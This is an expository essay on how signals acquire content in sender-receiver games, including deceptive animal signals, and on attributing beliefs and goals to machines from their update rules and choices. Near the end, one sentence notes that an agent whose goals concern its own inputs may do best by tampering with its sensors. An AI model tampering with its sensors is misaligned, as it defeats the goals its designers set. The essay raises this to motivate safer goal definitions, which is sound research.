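In a signalling game, the world is in one of several states, S1, S2 and so on, each with a fixed probability. A *sender* sees the state and sends one of the signals M1, M2 and so on. A *receiver* sees only the signal and performs one of the acts A1, A2 and so on. Both then receive payoffs that depend on the state and the act. The sender follows a rule that assigns signals to states, and the receiver follows a rule that assigns acts to signals. Either rule can involve chance.

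Lewis assumed that the players were rational and had beliefs about each other, so his version takes some content for granted. In 1996 Brian Skyrms dropped this assumption and let natural selection shape the rules. Planer and Godfrey-Smith, in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, add that trial-and-error learning and imitation of successful neighbours can also shape them. Neither player then has to understand the signals.

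### How an arbitrary signal acquires a use

Suppose there are two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. Both players get 1 if the receiver does A1 in S1 or A2 in S2, and otherwise both get 0. Their average payoffs are:

| | Receiver does A1 on M1, A2 on M2 | Receiver does A2 on M1, A1 on M2 | Receiver ignores signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender sends M1 in S1, M2 in S2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
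| Sender sends M2 in S1, M1 in S2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sender always sends the same signal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can gain by changing only their own rule. The two combinations with a payoff of 1 are strict equilibria, because a player who made such a change would get a lower payoff. Theorists call these two combinations *signalling systems*.

M1 is no better suited to S1 than to S2. But suppose that, by chance, 60% of the receivers in a population do A1 on M1 and A2 on M2, while 40% do the reverse. Senders who use M1 for S1 and M2 for S2 then get an average payoff of 0.6, and senders with the opposite rule get 0.4. The first group therefore leaves more offspring, which favours receivers who respond to M1 with A1. The majority grows until almost everyone uses M1 for S1. If most receivers had started with the opposite rule, senders would have come to use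 M1 for S2.

Skyrms reports in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games* that in simple cases almost every starting point leads to a signalling system. But when one state is much more likely than the other, populations often settle into *pooling*, where senders send the same signal in both states and receivers ignore it. If S1 has a probability of 0.9, for example, a receiver who always does A1 already earns 0.9, so signalling can add only 0.1. Even with three equally likely states, just under 5% of simulated populations failed to reach perfect signalling, according to results Martínez cites in *Deception as Cooperation*.

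In a signalling system, M1 is as reliably correlated with the act A1 as with the state S1, so it might be a report that S1 obtains or an order to do A1. Lewis suggested that a signal is more like a report if the receiver has more discretion about how to respond, and more like an order if the sender has more discretion about what to send. The definitions below concern only content about states.

### Informational content

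Skyrms defined the *informational content* of a signal M as a list, or vector, of the changes it makes to the probabilities of the states:

⟨log₂ [P(S1 | M) / P(S1)], log₂ [P(S2 | M) / P(S2)], …⟩

Suppose senders make mistakes, so that given M1, the probability of S1 is 0.9 and that of S2 is 0.1. Each state had a probability of 0.5 before the signal, so the entries for M1 are log₂ (0.9/0.5) ≈ +0.85 bits for S1 and log₂ (0.1/0.5) ≈ −2.32 bits for S2. Their average, weighted by the new probabilities, is about 0.53 bits, the same amount of information that the fuel gauge carried about its tank when it was right nine times in ten.

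This content can mislead, since a receiver who responds to M1 with A1 does the wrong thing one time in ten. Skyrms says that a signal carries *misinformation* when it raises the probability of a state that doesn't obtain or lowers the probability of the one that does, and in these cases M1 does both. But the vector still isn't false, because it already allows for these cases. In the same way, a forecast of a 90% chance of dry weather isn't false just because it rains.

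Skyrms also defined a *propositional content* for signals that reduce the probability of some states to zero, namely that one of the remaining states obtains. Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, proves that this content can't be false either. If the content of a signal M excludes a state, then P(state | M) = 0. Skyrms treats probabilities as frequencies, so nobody ever sends M in that state. But the content would be false only if someone did. One could count a state as excluded once its probability fell below 0.01, say, but Birch rejects this for the reasons that led Dretske to require certainty.

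Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, argues that a receiver needs to know how probable the states are, not how much the signal has changed their probabilities. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, for example, wants to know the chance of rain. He would therefore give the content of M1 as ⟨0.9, 0.1⟩ and measure its distance from the truth by −log₂ of the entry for the actual state. M1 is then 0.15 bits from the truth in S1 and 3.32 bits from it in S2. This is a useful measure of accuracy, but it treats every signal as a better or worse estimate, so it does not distinguish a lie from a poor estimate.

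### Functional content

Neither vector depends on payoffs. If every receiver did the worst possible act in every state, the signals would still carry the same information. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, therefore define a separate kind of content, which depends on why senders and receivers keep to their rules. A signal M has *functional content* only if:

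1. The system is at an equilibrium that some selection process maintains.
2. Receivers respond to M differently from the way they respond to at least one other available signal.
3. On some occasions when senders send M, a state obtains whose relation to the receivers' response helps to stabilise both sides' behaviour.

That state is the content of M. If several states play this role, the content is that one of them obtains.

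The exact definition compares payoffs with a baseline. Let A₀ be the receiver's best act in the absence of signals, and let vᵣ(A | S) and vₛ(A | S) be the payoffs to receiver and sender when the receiver does A in state S. The baselines are the average payoffs from always doing A₀:

bᵣ = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ) vᵣ(A₀ | Sᵢ) and bₛ = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ) vₛ(A₀ | Sᵢ)

For each act and state, take the smaller of the two players' gains over the baseline:

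d(Aⱼ | Sᵢ) = min(vᵣ(Aⱼ | Sᵢ) − bᵣ, vₛ(Aⱼ | Sᵢ) − bₛ)

Each state then gets a score,

xᵢ = P(Sᵢ | M) Σⱼ P(Aⱼ | M) d(Aⱼ | Sᵢ),

provided that the receiver's response to M in that state gives *both* players an average payoff above their baselines. Otherwise xᵢ = 0. The functional content of M is the vector of these scores, each divided by their total so that they sum to one. The entries measure how much each state contributes to keeping the signal in use, and are not probabilities.

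In the two-state signalling system, both baselines are 0.5, and M1 leads to a payoff of 1 in S1. The functional content of M1 is therefore ⟨1, 0⟩, or simply *S1*. The probabilities given M1 are also ⟨1, 0⟩, so the two kinds of content are the same here.

### A dishonest mating signal

They differ in a courtship game. Males are of high quality (S1) or low quality (S2), and females either mate or refuse. Mating gives any male a payoff of 2. It gives a female 2 if the male is of high quality and 0 if he isn't. Refusal gives both of them 1. Males can send M1, which lowers a high-quality male's payoff by ¼ and a low-quality male's by ½, or M2, which lowers neither.

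At one equilibrium, every high-quality male sends M1, along with just enough low-quality males to make up half of those sending it. Females refuse all males who send M2 and accept half of those who send M1. A low-quality male who sends M1 gets 1.5 on average, minus 0.5 for the signal, which equals the 1 he would get by sending M2. A female who accepts a male sending M1 gets 2 or 0 with equal probability, so on average she gets 1, the same as she would get by refusing him.

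Given M1, the two states are equally probable, so M1 rules out neither and has no propositional content on Skyrms's account. Its functional content depends on how payoffs compare with a baseline without signals. High-quality males must be a minority here, so a female without signals would do best to refuse everyone, which makes both baselines 1. In S1, the females' response to M1 gives each side an average of 1.5 (1.25 for the male after subtracting what he loses by signalling). In S2, it gives the female only 0.5, which is below her baseline, so S2 scores zero. M1 therefore means *high-quality male*, and it is false whenever a low-quality male sends it.

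Shea and colleagues call this deception if the female then mates, because a false signal has led her to do something that benefits the sender and harms her. If she refuses, it is only attempted deception. M2 has no functional content, and they suggest treating it as the absence of a signal.

In this example, females average 1 whether they respond to M1 or refuse every male, because the gains from mating with high-quality males offset the losses from mating with the others. If M1 came only from low-quality males, selection would favour females who ignored it.

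Requiring an equilibrium also excludes populations that only stay near one. *Exploring the importance of stochasticity to hybrid equilibria* simulated a signalling game and found that populations evolve towards hybrid equilibria, in which signalling is partly honest, but often swing widely around them. Strictly, signals in those populations have no functional content, so a definition for real animals would have to allow for such populations.

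### Withholding and error

Saying less than one knows is different from lying. In an example from Skyrms, there are three equally likely states, and in both S1 and S2, act A3 gives the sender a payoff of 10 and the receiver 8. The receiver would prefer A1 in S1 and A2 in S2, where its payoff would be 10 but the sender's only 2. The sender therefore sends M1 in both states, and the receiver does A3. Skyrms calls this deception because in each of these states M1 raises the probability of the other. Godfrey-Smith disagrees because M1 means *S1 or S2*, which is true whenever it is sent. Its functional content is also *S1 or S2*, because the receiver's payoff of 8 is still above its baseline of about 6.7. Martínez also objects that, on Skyrms's account, some fully cooperative uses of a channel count as deceptive.

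Informative signalling can persist despite considerable conflict between the preferences of sender and receiver. Planer and Godfrey-Smith describe a computer search of hundreds of thousands of three-state games, which found that informative signalling was more common the more closely the players' preferences agreed. The search also found a few games that sustain informative signals even though sender and receiver rank the acts in opposite orders in every state.

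Shea and colleagues also describe a game with three equally likely states and only two signals. Sender and receiver get the same payoffs:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| S2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| S3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Senders send M1 in states S1 and S2, and M2 in S3. Receivers respond to M1 with act A1 and to M2 with A3. Without signals, the best act is A3, which has an average payoff of 4. A1 yields more than this in S1 but exactly 4 in S2, so the functional content of M1 is *S1* alone. Shea and colleagues present the mating game as their first case of false content, but their definition implies that M1 is already false here in S2, even though the players' interests are identical and the sender has no better signal to send.

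This may be the right result when an eye can't distinguish flies from drifting specks, since only the flies make snapping worthwhile. But the result depends on very small differences in payoff. If A1's payoff in S2 were 4.1 instead of 4, the vector would change only from ⟨1, 0, 0⟩ to about ⟨0.97, 0.03, 0⟩, but the content in words would change from *S1* to *S1 or S2*, and M1 would never be false.

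### The nearest separating equilibrium

Birch explains false content by defining a signal's propositional content as the information it would carry at the *separating equilibrium* nearest to the population's present state. At a separating equilibrium, senders use a different signal for each state of the world, so every signal identifies that state with certainty. If the game has no such equilibrium, the nearest one is the one that the smallest change in the game's payoffs would create.

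Birch's example is the Philip Sidney game, named after a dying Elizabethan soldier who is said to have given his water to another wounded man. A sender is either needy or healthy and can pay a cost *c* to signal. A relative then decides whether to give up some water, at a cost *d* to itself. The water is worth *a* to a needy sender and a smaller amount *b* to a healthy one. If the two are related to degree *r*, getting water by signalling costs the sender *c* + *rd*, because it shares in its relative's loss. Honest signalling requires

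*a* ≥ *c* + *rd* ≥ *b*.

Suppose *a* is 0.9, *b* is 0.5, *r* is 0.5, *d* is 0.4 and *c* is 0.1. Then *c* + *rd* is 0.3, which is less than *b*, so healthy senders can also gain by signalling, and at equilibrium some of them do. Raising the cost of the signal to 0.3 would remove their gain, and only needy senders would then signal. On Birch's account, the signal therefore means *I am needy* even at the original cost, and it is false when a healthy sender uses it.

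*Propositional content in signals* (Skyrms and Barrett 2019) gives a counterexample to Birch's proposal with three states and three signals. Senders send M1 in both S1 and S2. In S3 they send M2 1% of the time and M3 99% of the time. Receivers nearly always respond to M1 with A1, and respond to both M2 and M3 with A3, the right act for S3. The smallest change that would give each state its own signal is to start using M2 for S2. Birch's proposal therefore implies that M2 means *S2* and is false every time it is sent, although senders use it only in S3 and it always leads to the right act. Functional content gives M2 the more plausible meaning, *S3*.

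Skyrms and Barrett prefer to determine a signal's content from the contexts in which sender and receiver have common interests. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating flash of *Photinus* females and eat the males that respond. On their view, the flash gets its meaning from its use by *Photinus* females who want to mate, so it is false when a *Photuris* female produces it. But Artiga, in *Models, Information and Meaning*, questions whether common interest rules out error. A sender may want the receiver to get things right and still misjudge the state.

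### Who divides the world into states

All these calculations start from a list of states chosen by the modeller. Birch calls the difficulty of choosing them in a principled way the *partition problem*. Vervet monkeys, for example, have an alarm call for leopards, which they occasionally give when they see a cheetah. If the model treats leopards and cheetahs as separate states, the call can be false. If it has a single state, *large cat nearby*, the call is true in both cases.

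Artiga points out that the modeller must decide what the states stand for as well as how many there are. Three states might be an eagle, a leopard and a snake, or a screech, a growl and a hiss. If the choice depends on the modeller's interests, the meaning of a vervet's call depends on the modeller's thoughts, which already have content. If the choice follows from an objective principle, Artiga argues, that principle is probably already a theory of content, so the game assumes the theory it was meant to provide.

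Birch suggests that payoffs could determine which states count as distinct, by treating two states as one if every act has the same payoff in both. This would merge leopards and cheetahs if they posed exactly the same danger whatever a vervet did. But in nature payoffs vary with small differences, such as how far away a leopard is, so Birch worries that few populations would have anything close to a separate signal for every state. Payoffs also can't determine how to describe a state. A frog's snap has the same payoff whether the modeller labels the state *fly* or *frog food*, as long as all the flies are food.

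Artiga does not direct his main arguments at functional content. Shea and colleagues can accept that their game presupposes a theory, because they present functional content as a finer-grained version of teleosemantics. Artiga's dilemma is a stronger objection to the claim that meaning is simply information. He compares signalling models to a machine that the economist Bill Phillips built to model the British economy with water in tanks and pipes. The machine helped explain and predict how money would flow, but that didn't show that money is water.

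Planer and Godfrey-Smith doubt that any one relation between a signal and the world has to be *the* meaning. They think that once we have described the senders' and receivers' rules, what they achieve and why they persist, nothing is left to explain. This view is reasonable when the different relations agree, but in the mating game they differ. When a low-quality male sends M1, its functional content is false, while on Skyrms's account the signal only misleads, by raising the probability that the male is of high quality. Anyone who wants to call the signal a lie has to choose between these two accounts.

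Once the possible states are listed, payoffs can determine a signal's content where correlation doesn't. M1 in the mating game is equally likely to come from either kind of male, and it means *high quality* only because of the females' payoffs from mating. But the game starts with a sender that can already tell the states apart and a receiver that already has suitable acts available. The simplest games also treat each signal as a whole. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) notes that receivers in earlier models didn't interpret the parts of a message separately, even when senders had combined parts to make it, and it presents new models in which they do.

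Signalling games also take the payoffs as given. If the payoffs are numbers of offspring, they don't presuppose anyone's beliefs or wishes. But in Lewis's original version they reflect what rational players prefer, and preferences already have content.

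## Attributing beliefs and goals to a formally described agent

The definition of a signalling game includes the payoffs. An engineer who has only a machine's update rule and outputs has no list of payoffs, so she has to infer the machine's goals and beliefs together. People do this with each other all the time, and Dennett based his theory of belief on this practice.

### The intentional stance

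Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, one uses its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, one assumes that it will do what it was built to do. People can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but if the clock is filled with liquid helium, they will have to use physics instead. From the *intentional stance*, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to want and what it ought to believe given what it has been exposed to, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

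Dennett claims that a system is a believer in the fullest sense if the intentional strategy reliably predicts a large amount of its behaviour. Such a system believes that p if p is among its beliefs on the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour.

For Dennett, an object counts as having beliefs and desires only if attributing them adds predictive power. Otherwise even the lectern in his lecture room would qualify. It could be treated as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will stay put. Dennett excludes the lectern because everyone already knew that it would do nothing, and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

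A harder objection is that the theory makes belief depend on the predictor's limitations. Engineers can predict a thermostat's behavior without mentioning beliefs, and Martians clever enough to track every particle could predict people in the same way. Dennett replies that these Martians would miss something. A woman answers the phone and says, "You're coming home early? And bringing the boss to dinner? Pick up a bottle of wine." A human who overhears her predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle. A Martian could make the same prediction only by calculating the whole journey, including the braking that avoids a collision five miles away. He would also fail to see that the driver could have bought the wine in countless physically different ways with the same result.

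On this view, people can choose whether to take the stance, but whether it would succeed is an objective matter. This also lets the theory avoid the interpreter regress, because the pattern exists even if nobody looks for it.

Dennett accepts that a simple thermostat's states could equally well be about the water in a tank or the speed of a train. But if engineers give it eyes, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying its own fuel, each addition rules out some of the other things it could be controlling. Eventually only one interpretation is left in practice, though others always remain possible in principle. Dennett, following McCarthy, compares this to a coded message, which is less likely to have two unrelated decipherings the longer it is.

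### Interpretation maps

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, formalize part of what it means to attribute beliefs to a machine. They ask whether the machine's states change as beliefs should, which is a question of consistency, not predictive success.

Their machine has a set of states *Y*, a set of inputs *S*, and an update rule that may involve chance. In the simplest case, an interpretation adds three things:

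1. A set *H* of hypotheses about something the machine can't observe directly.
2. A model φ, which gives the probability φ(*s* | *h*) of each input *s* if hypothesis *h* is true.
3. An *interpretation map* ψ, which assigns to each state *y* a probability distribution over *H*. This distribution is the belief that the machine has in state *y*.

The interpretation is consistent if the beliefs obey Bayes' rule. Whenever the machine can go from *y* to *y*′ on input *s*,

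ψ(*h* | *y*′) = ψ(*h* | *y*) φ(*s* | *h*) / Σₖ ψ(*k* | *y*) φ(*s* | *k*),

where the sum runs over every hypothesis *k* in *H*. The left side is the belief that the map assigns to the new state. The right side is the belief that a perfect reasoner would reach from the old one after seeing *s*. If the old belief gave *s* a probability of zero, the denominator is zero and the machine may do anything. A more general version of the condition covers hidden facts that change over time.

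The real environment doesn't appear in this equation, so a machine's beliefs can be consistent and still be wrong. The equation still rules out many attributions. Suppose a machine with finitely many states chooses its next state by rolling a die, so any state can follow any other whatever the input. Virgo and colleagues prove that every consistent map then assigns the same belief to all the machine's states, which means it never learns anything.

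Other machines have too many interpretations. For example, a machine that counts the heads and tails in a series of coin tosses is in state (3,1) after three heads and one tail. The coin lands heads with unknown probability θ. A *Beta distribution*, Beta(*a*, *b*), is a belief about θ with density proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹, and anyone who holds it expects heads on the next toss with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*).

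One map assigns Beta(4,2) to (3,1), which gives heads a probability of 0.667. This is in effect the reading that Virgo and colleagues give, and it implies that the machine started out treating every value of θ as equally likely. A second map assigns Beta(5,3) to (3,1), which gives heads a probability of 0.625, because on this reading the machine started out expecting the coin to be roughly fair. If the next toss is heads, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by θ, which adds one to *a*. The first belief should then become Beta(5,2) and the second Beta(6,3), and the two maps assign these beliefs to (4,1). Under either map, the machine's beliefs update correctly after every toss.

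Readings of the counter can even differ in their hypotheses. Virgo and colleagues describe one in which the coin's probability of landing heads is either 0.75 or 0.25. State (3,1) is then a belief, with probability 0.9, that the coin is biased towards heads, and the predicted probability of heads is 0.7.

Every interpretation would also remain consistent if we relabelled the inputs as wet and dry days, much as relabelling turned the thermostat into a trading program. Virgo and colleagues accept that a machine's internal workings can't determine which interpretation is correct, and suggest in a footnote that its designer's intentions or its evolution might.

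### Adding goals

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, extend the method to machines that act. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of choice under uncertainty. It specifies hidden states, how actions change them, what the agent observes, and a reward for each combination of hidden state and action. The agent aims to maximise its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

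Their machine has an output that depends on its state. It counts as an agent, relative to a given POMDP, if it meets two conditions:

1. An interpretation map assigns it beliefs about the hidden states that update by Bayes' rule.
2. In every state, its output is an action that is optimal given the belief assigned to that state.

Biehl and Virgo prove that such machines exist by building one from a problem that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability of one of two hidden states. The machine takes one action when the number is below 0.1188 and the other when it isn't.

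The rewards are part of the interpretation, and the machine never receives them. Suppose that before each toss the coin counter can buy a ticket for 0.65 that pays 1 if the coin lands heads. A ticket is then worth buying only if the probability of heads is above 0.65. In state (3,1) the machine buys one. Buying is optimal on the first reading, which puts the probability at 0.667, but not on the second, which puts it at 0.625, so the assumed goal excludes the second reading. But an interpreter can keep the second reading by changing the goal. Buying is optimal on that reading if the assumed goal counts the ticket as costing only 0.6.

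This exchange works for a single state, but Biehl and Virgo's definition covers every state. Suppose the machine buys exactly the tickets worth buying under the first reading at a price of 0.65. After 20 heads and 12 tails, the first reading gives heads a probability of 0.618, so the machine doesn't buy. The second reading gives 0.611, so the machine should buy at a price of 0.6. No other fixed price makes the second reading fit the machine's purchases in every state.

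A subtler exchange works everywhere. The second reading's belief is always the first reading's belief multiplied by θ(1 − θ) and rescaled. If the interpreter divides the reward for buying a ticket by θ(1 − θ), the two factors cancel, and the expected reward is positive in exactly the same states as before. (Strictly, Biehl and Virgo's definition requires θ to come from a finite list of values, but the argument is the same.) On this reading, the machine starts out expecting a roughly fair coin but cares more about tickets on lopsided coins, with stakes about 11 times the basic amount when θ is 0.9 and 4 times when the coin is fair. The definition allows this contrived-sounding reading because it lets rewards depend on hidden states.

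On a third reading, the price stays at 0.65 and the stakes stay constant, and the machine starts with a Beta(14,8) prior, a fairly strong expectation that the coin favours heads.

| Starting belief | Assumed reward for a ticket | Buy at (3,1)? | Buy at (20,12)? | Fits every state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | Price 0.65 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Beta(2,2) | Price 0.65 | No | No | No |
| Beta(2,2) | Price 0.6 | Yes | Yes | No |
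| Beta(2,2) | Price 0.65, stakes vary with θ | Yes | No | Yes |
| Beta(14,8) | Price 0.65 | Yes | No | Yes |

### What choices reveal

Ramsey, whose chicken avoided the poisonous caterpillars, had a method for measuring beliefs and desires together. In an essay of 1926, he began with a proposition whose truth the agent doesn't care about in itself, such as whether a certain coin lands heads. Suppose she prefers cheese to bread, but doesn't mind whether she gets cheese on heads and bread on tails or the reverse. Then she must think heads and tails equally likely. Bets on this coin can now show how much more she wants one thing than another. And once her desires have numbers, the odds she accepts on any other proposition show how strongly she believes it. If she is indifferent between getting *B* for certain and a gamble that gives her *A* if *q* is true and *C* if it isn't, her degree of belief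 in *q* is

[u(*B*) − u(*C*)] / [u(*A*) − u(*C*)],

where u measures how much she wants each thing.

Leonard Savage proved a more general result in 1954. He considered an agent who ranks every possible act, where an act is any assignment of consequences to states of the world. If her ranking meets certain rationality conditions, she ranks acts as if by expected utility. The ranking determines exactly one probability function, and a utility function that is unique except for its zero point and unit. Philosophers call results of this kind *representation theorems*.

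Representation theorems seem to offer what success semantics lacked, a way to fix beliefs and desires without assuming either. Savage's theorem requires an agent that ranks all possible acts, but the coin counter only buys or refuses one kind of ticket at one price. Beta(1,1) and Beta(14,8) therefore both fit its behavior, though the choices of a machine offered tickets at every price would distinguish them. The reading with varying stakes is harder to rule out. It violates Savage's assumption that a given prize is worth the same to the agent in every state of the world. Without this assumption, one can always multiply the probability of each state by some factor and divide the utilities in that state by the same factor. The agent's choices don't show whether the assumption is true.

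An interpreter who already knows what an agent wants can infer much about its beliefs from its choices. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that chooses between two treatments. At the point where it switches from one to the other, their expected utilities must be equal, and solving that equation gives the agent's estimates of what the treatments do. A theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt generalises this method. If an agent does nearly as well as possible after each of many interventions on its surroundings, then in almost all cases that meet the theorem's assumptions, its choices determine an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that affect its utility. The model's error shrinks to zero as the agent's performance approaches the best possible. A thermostat would not perform well enough across interventions for the theorem to apply, since it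 controls the temperature only while the boiler and sensor stay connected in the usual way.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well an agent's observed behaviour predicts what it will do in new situations. Assuming that a world model guides the agent, they derive bounds on its behaviour in environments where it has not been observed. These are the tightest bounds that can be derived from behaviour alone.

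### Irrational agents

Ramsey and Savage assume that the agent is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They model a person as a reward function *R* paired with a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, and contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with a policy π if p(*R*) = π. They assume that the observer knows the person's policy perfectly, and so can already predict everything the person will do.

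Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three especially simple pairs, which are easy to apply to the ticket-buying machine:

1. It wants nothing, and its planner buys those tickets whatever it wants.
2. It gets a reward of 1 whenever it does what it in fact does, and it is perfectly rational.
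3. It gets a penalty of 1 whenever it does what it in fact does, and it always chooses the worst option available.

The paper measures the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and argues that simplicity favours the three pairs above. Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair yields the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three pairs are hardly more complex than the policy, because one can construct them from it in a few steps. A realistic account of a human being has to specify both her desires and her biases, which the paper argues takes more information. Reversing both the planner and the reward in the realistic account gives another that is about as simple, in which she wants the opposite of everything she seems to want.

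A program's length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the realistic pair has the shortest program. The paper acknowledges that nobody has a settled account of which languages are reasonable, so its main result is only semi-formal. The weaker theorem, that any reward fits any policy, doesn't depend on the choice of language.

They conclude that inferring preferences requires *normative assumptions*, which can't come from observation. People evidently share some of these, since they often agree about who is being irrational. Dennett's instructions for taking the intentional stance are such assumptions. He tells the interpreter to attribute the beliefs and desires the system *ought* to have, starting from perfect rationality and revising downwards where necessary. This rules out the machine that always chooses the worst option, but it doesn't obviously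 rule out the perfectly rational machine that wants to do exactly what it does, unless the interpreter also has a view about which desires make sense.

### Looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees only behaviour. June Ku's proposal, set out in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, also uses the inner workings of the agent. It is part of a plan for an AI that would work out human values, and it supposes that the AI has unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and of the brains in it. The AI looks for a decision algorithm, with states that play the roles of degrees of belief and preferences, that meets three requirements:

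1. Its structure mirrors the causal structure of the brain.
2. It gives the most compressed description of the brain's behaviour.
3. It is charitable, which means that it makes the person as coherent and as good at pursuing her ends as possible.

The first requirement counts against some of Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs. If a brain makes decisions by comparing options, a planner that outputs a fixed policy and ignores the reward doesn't match what happens inside the brain. The third requirement is an explicit normative assumption. Unlike compression alone, it counts against the planner that always chooses the worst option.

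The requirement to mirror causal structure helps only if a physical system has a definite computational structure to mirror, which some philosophers deny. The three requirements may also conflict, and then the result depends on how much weight each gets. When a reader doubted that anyone knew how to compute all this, Ku answered that only the measure of compression is strictly uncomputable, and that a finite approximation could replace it, though the calculation would still be impossibly long in practice. That answer is fair, because a theory of what beliefs consist in doesn't have to be a usable procedure.

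An algorithm of this kind gives only the syntax of someone's thoughts, so a second stage adds the semantics. Sensory states refer to their own occurrence, and other states get their content from logical and causal combinations of these, as in "whatever causes this sensation". A sensory state is therefore true whenever it occurs, and on this account only the combinations can be false. The frog's state *R* could be false only if the frog had something like the concept of a cause. The account also uses descriptions to refer to the outside world, so it is open to Putnam's question about what fixes the reference of "causes".

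### Good regulators

Few real systems update their beliefs perfectly or always choose the best action, but one theorem requires much less of them. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", although their proof covered only some regulators. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that covers all regulators, using a different notion of a model.

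In the model, time passes in steps and nothing happens by chance. The agent has a set of states *X*, and its state determines its action. The environment has a set of states *Y*, and responds to each action by changing state and sending the agent a sensor reading, which then changes the agent's state. An observer chooses a *good set* *G*, which contains the pairs of agent state and environment state that count as success. The agent is a *good regulator* if *G* has a non-empty subset *R*, called a *regulating set*, such that whenever the current pair is in *R*, the next pair is too. The agent therefore keeps succeeding once the pair is in *R*.

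Beliefs here are sets of possibilities, without probabilities. In state *x*, the agent believes that the environment is in one of the states in

ψ(*x*) = {*y* : (*x*, *y*) is in *R*},

and its goal is that the environment be in one of the states in

N(*x*) = {*y* : (*x*, *y*) is in *G*}.

According to the theorem, the agent is a good regulator, with these sets *G* and *R*, if and only if its beliefs update correctly, it has a non-empty belief in at least one state, and it always believes that its goal is satisfied. Updating correctly means never ruling out a possibility that the earlier belief, the action and the new reading leave open, though the agent may forget things it could have known. The short proof uses the fact that *R* always leads back into *R* exactly when, if the environment is in a state the agent considers possible, its next state is one the agent will then consider possible.

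The thermostat with a memory illustrates this if its command depends only on whether its state is *on* or *off*. Suppose the room warms by one degree at each step while the heating is on and cools by one degree while it is off. The thermostat switches on at 18 degrees and off at 22, and anything from 18 to 22 counts as good. Starting from *on* at 18 degrees, the room warms to 22, cools to 18, and starts again. The pairs of state and temperature in this cycle form a regulating set. In it, *on* occurs with temperatures from 18 to 21 and *off* with temperatures from 19 to 22, so each state is the belief that the room's temperature is in the corresponding range.

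If the lamp goes back under the sensor, the heating stays off while the room falls to 15. Under the same interpretation as before, the state *off* is then a false belief about the room. Another observer could treat the temperature at the sensor as the environment, and choose a good set wide enough that the thermostat is still doing well and has no false beliefs. Virgo and colleagues accept this. The observer decides where the agent ends and its environment begins, what the agent is trying to do, and which regulating set to use, and they say none of these seems to be an inherent property of the system. They add that not every interpretation works, because the patterns that allow one are real.

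The theorem also applies to a doorstop, which has only one state and so one unchanging belief. The paper calls such a model trivial and contrasts it with that of a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue because her success depends on what she learns. It doesn't yet offer a measure of how trivial a model is. It also mentions ways to remove the observer's choices, such as defining the good set as the states in which an organism still exists. Teleosemantics would base these choices on what the system was selected for. If the thermostat's function is to warm the room, the first observer is right about the lamp.

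### What a goal is about

On all these accounts, a goal is a preference among states of a model. Biehl and Virgo say that the hidden states need to exist only "in the mathematical sense". But someone who wants a warm room wants the actual room to be warm, so the model has to be connected to the room in some way.

An agent with goals about its own inputs may do best by tampering with its sensors. For this reason, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) defines goals over a model that the agent learns from its observations and actions. The designer specifies the objects that matter, and the agent matches these specifications to objects in its model.

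Matching a goal to an agent's model becomes difficult when the model changes. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its classical physics defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined. Its goal no longer applies to anything in its model, which De Blanc calls an *ontological crisis*.

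His solution is to translate the new model into the old one. Let *f*(*y* | *x*) be the probability with which the translation sends state *x* of the new model to state *y* of the old one. If U₀ was the old utility function, the new one is

U₁(*x*) = Σᵧ *f*(*y* | *x*) U₀(*y*).

To find *f*, the agent looks for two translations between the models, one in each direction, that let each model predict as accurately as possible how the other's states change after each action and what the agent observes.

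De Blanc tests this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent at first thinks the corridor has four positions, then discovers there are five. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The best translation his program found in ten runs maps each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and divides the new middle position about equally between the two old middle positions. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right end.

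The method ignores the labels on states and compares only structure, which recalls Newman's objection that structure alone fits almost anything. The method does keep the actions and sensor signals fixed, which stops the agent from confusing left with right. But two identical corridors in different buildings would have the same structure, actions and signals, so the translation can't show which corridor the goal was about. The translation preserves the goal's role within the agent's models, and a separate account must connect those models to a particular corridor. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models.

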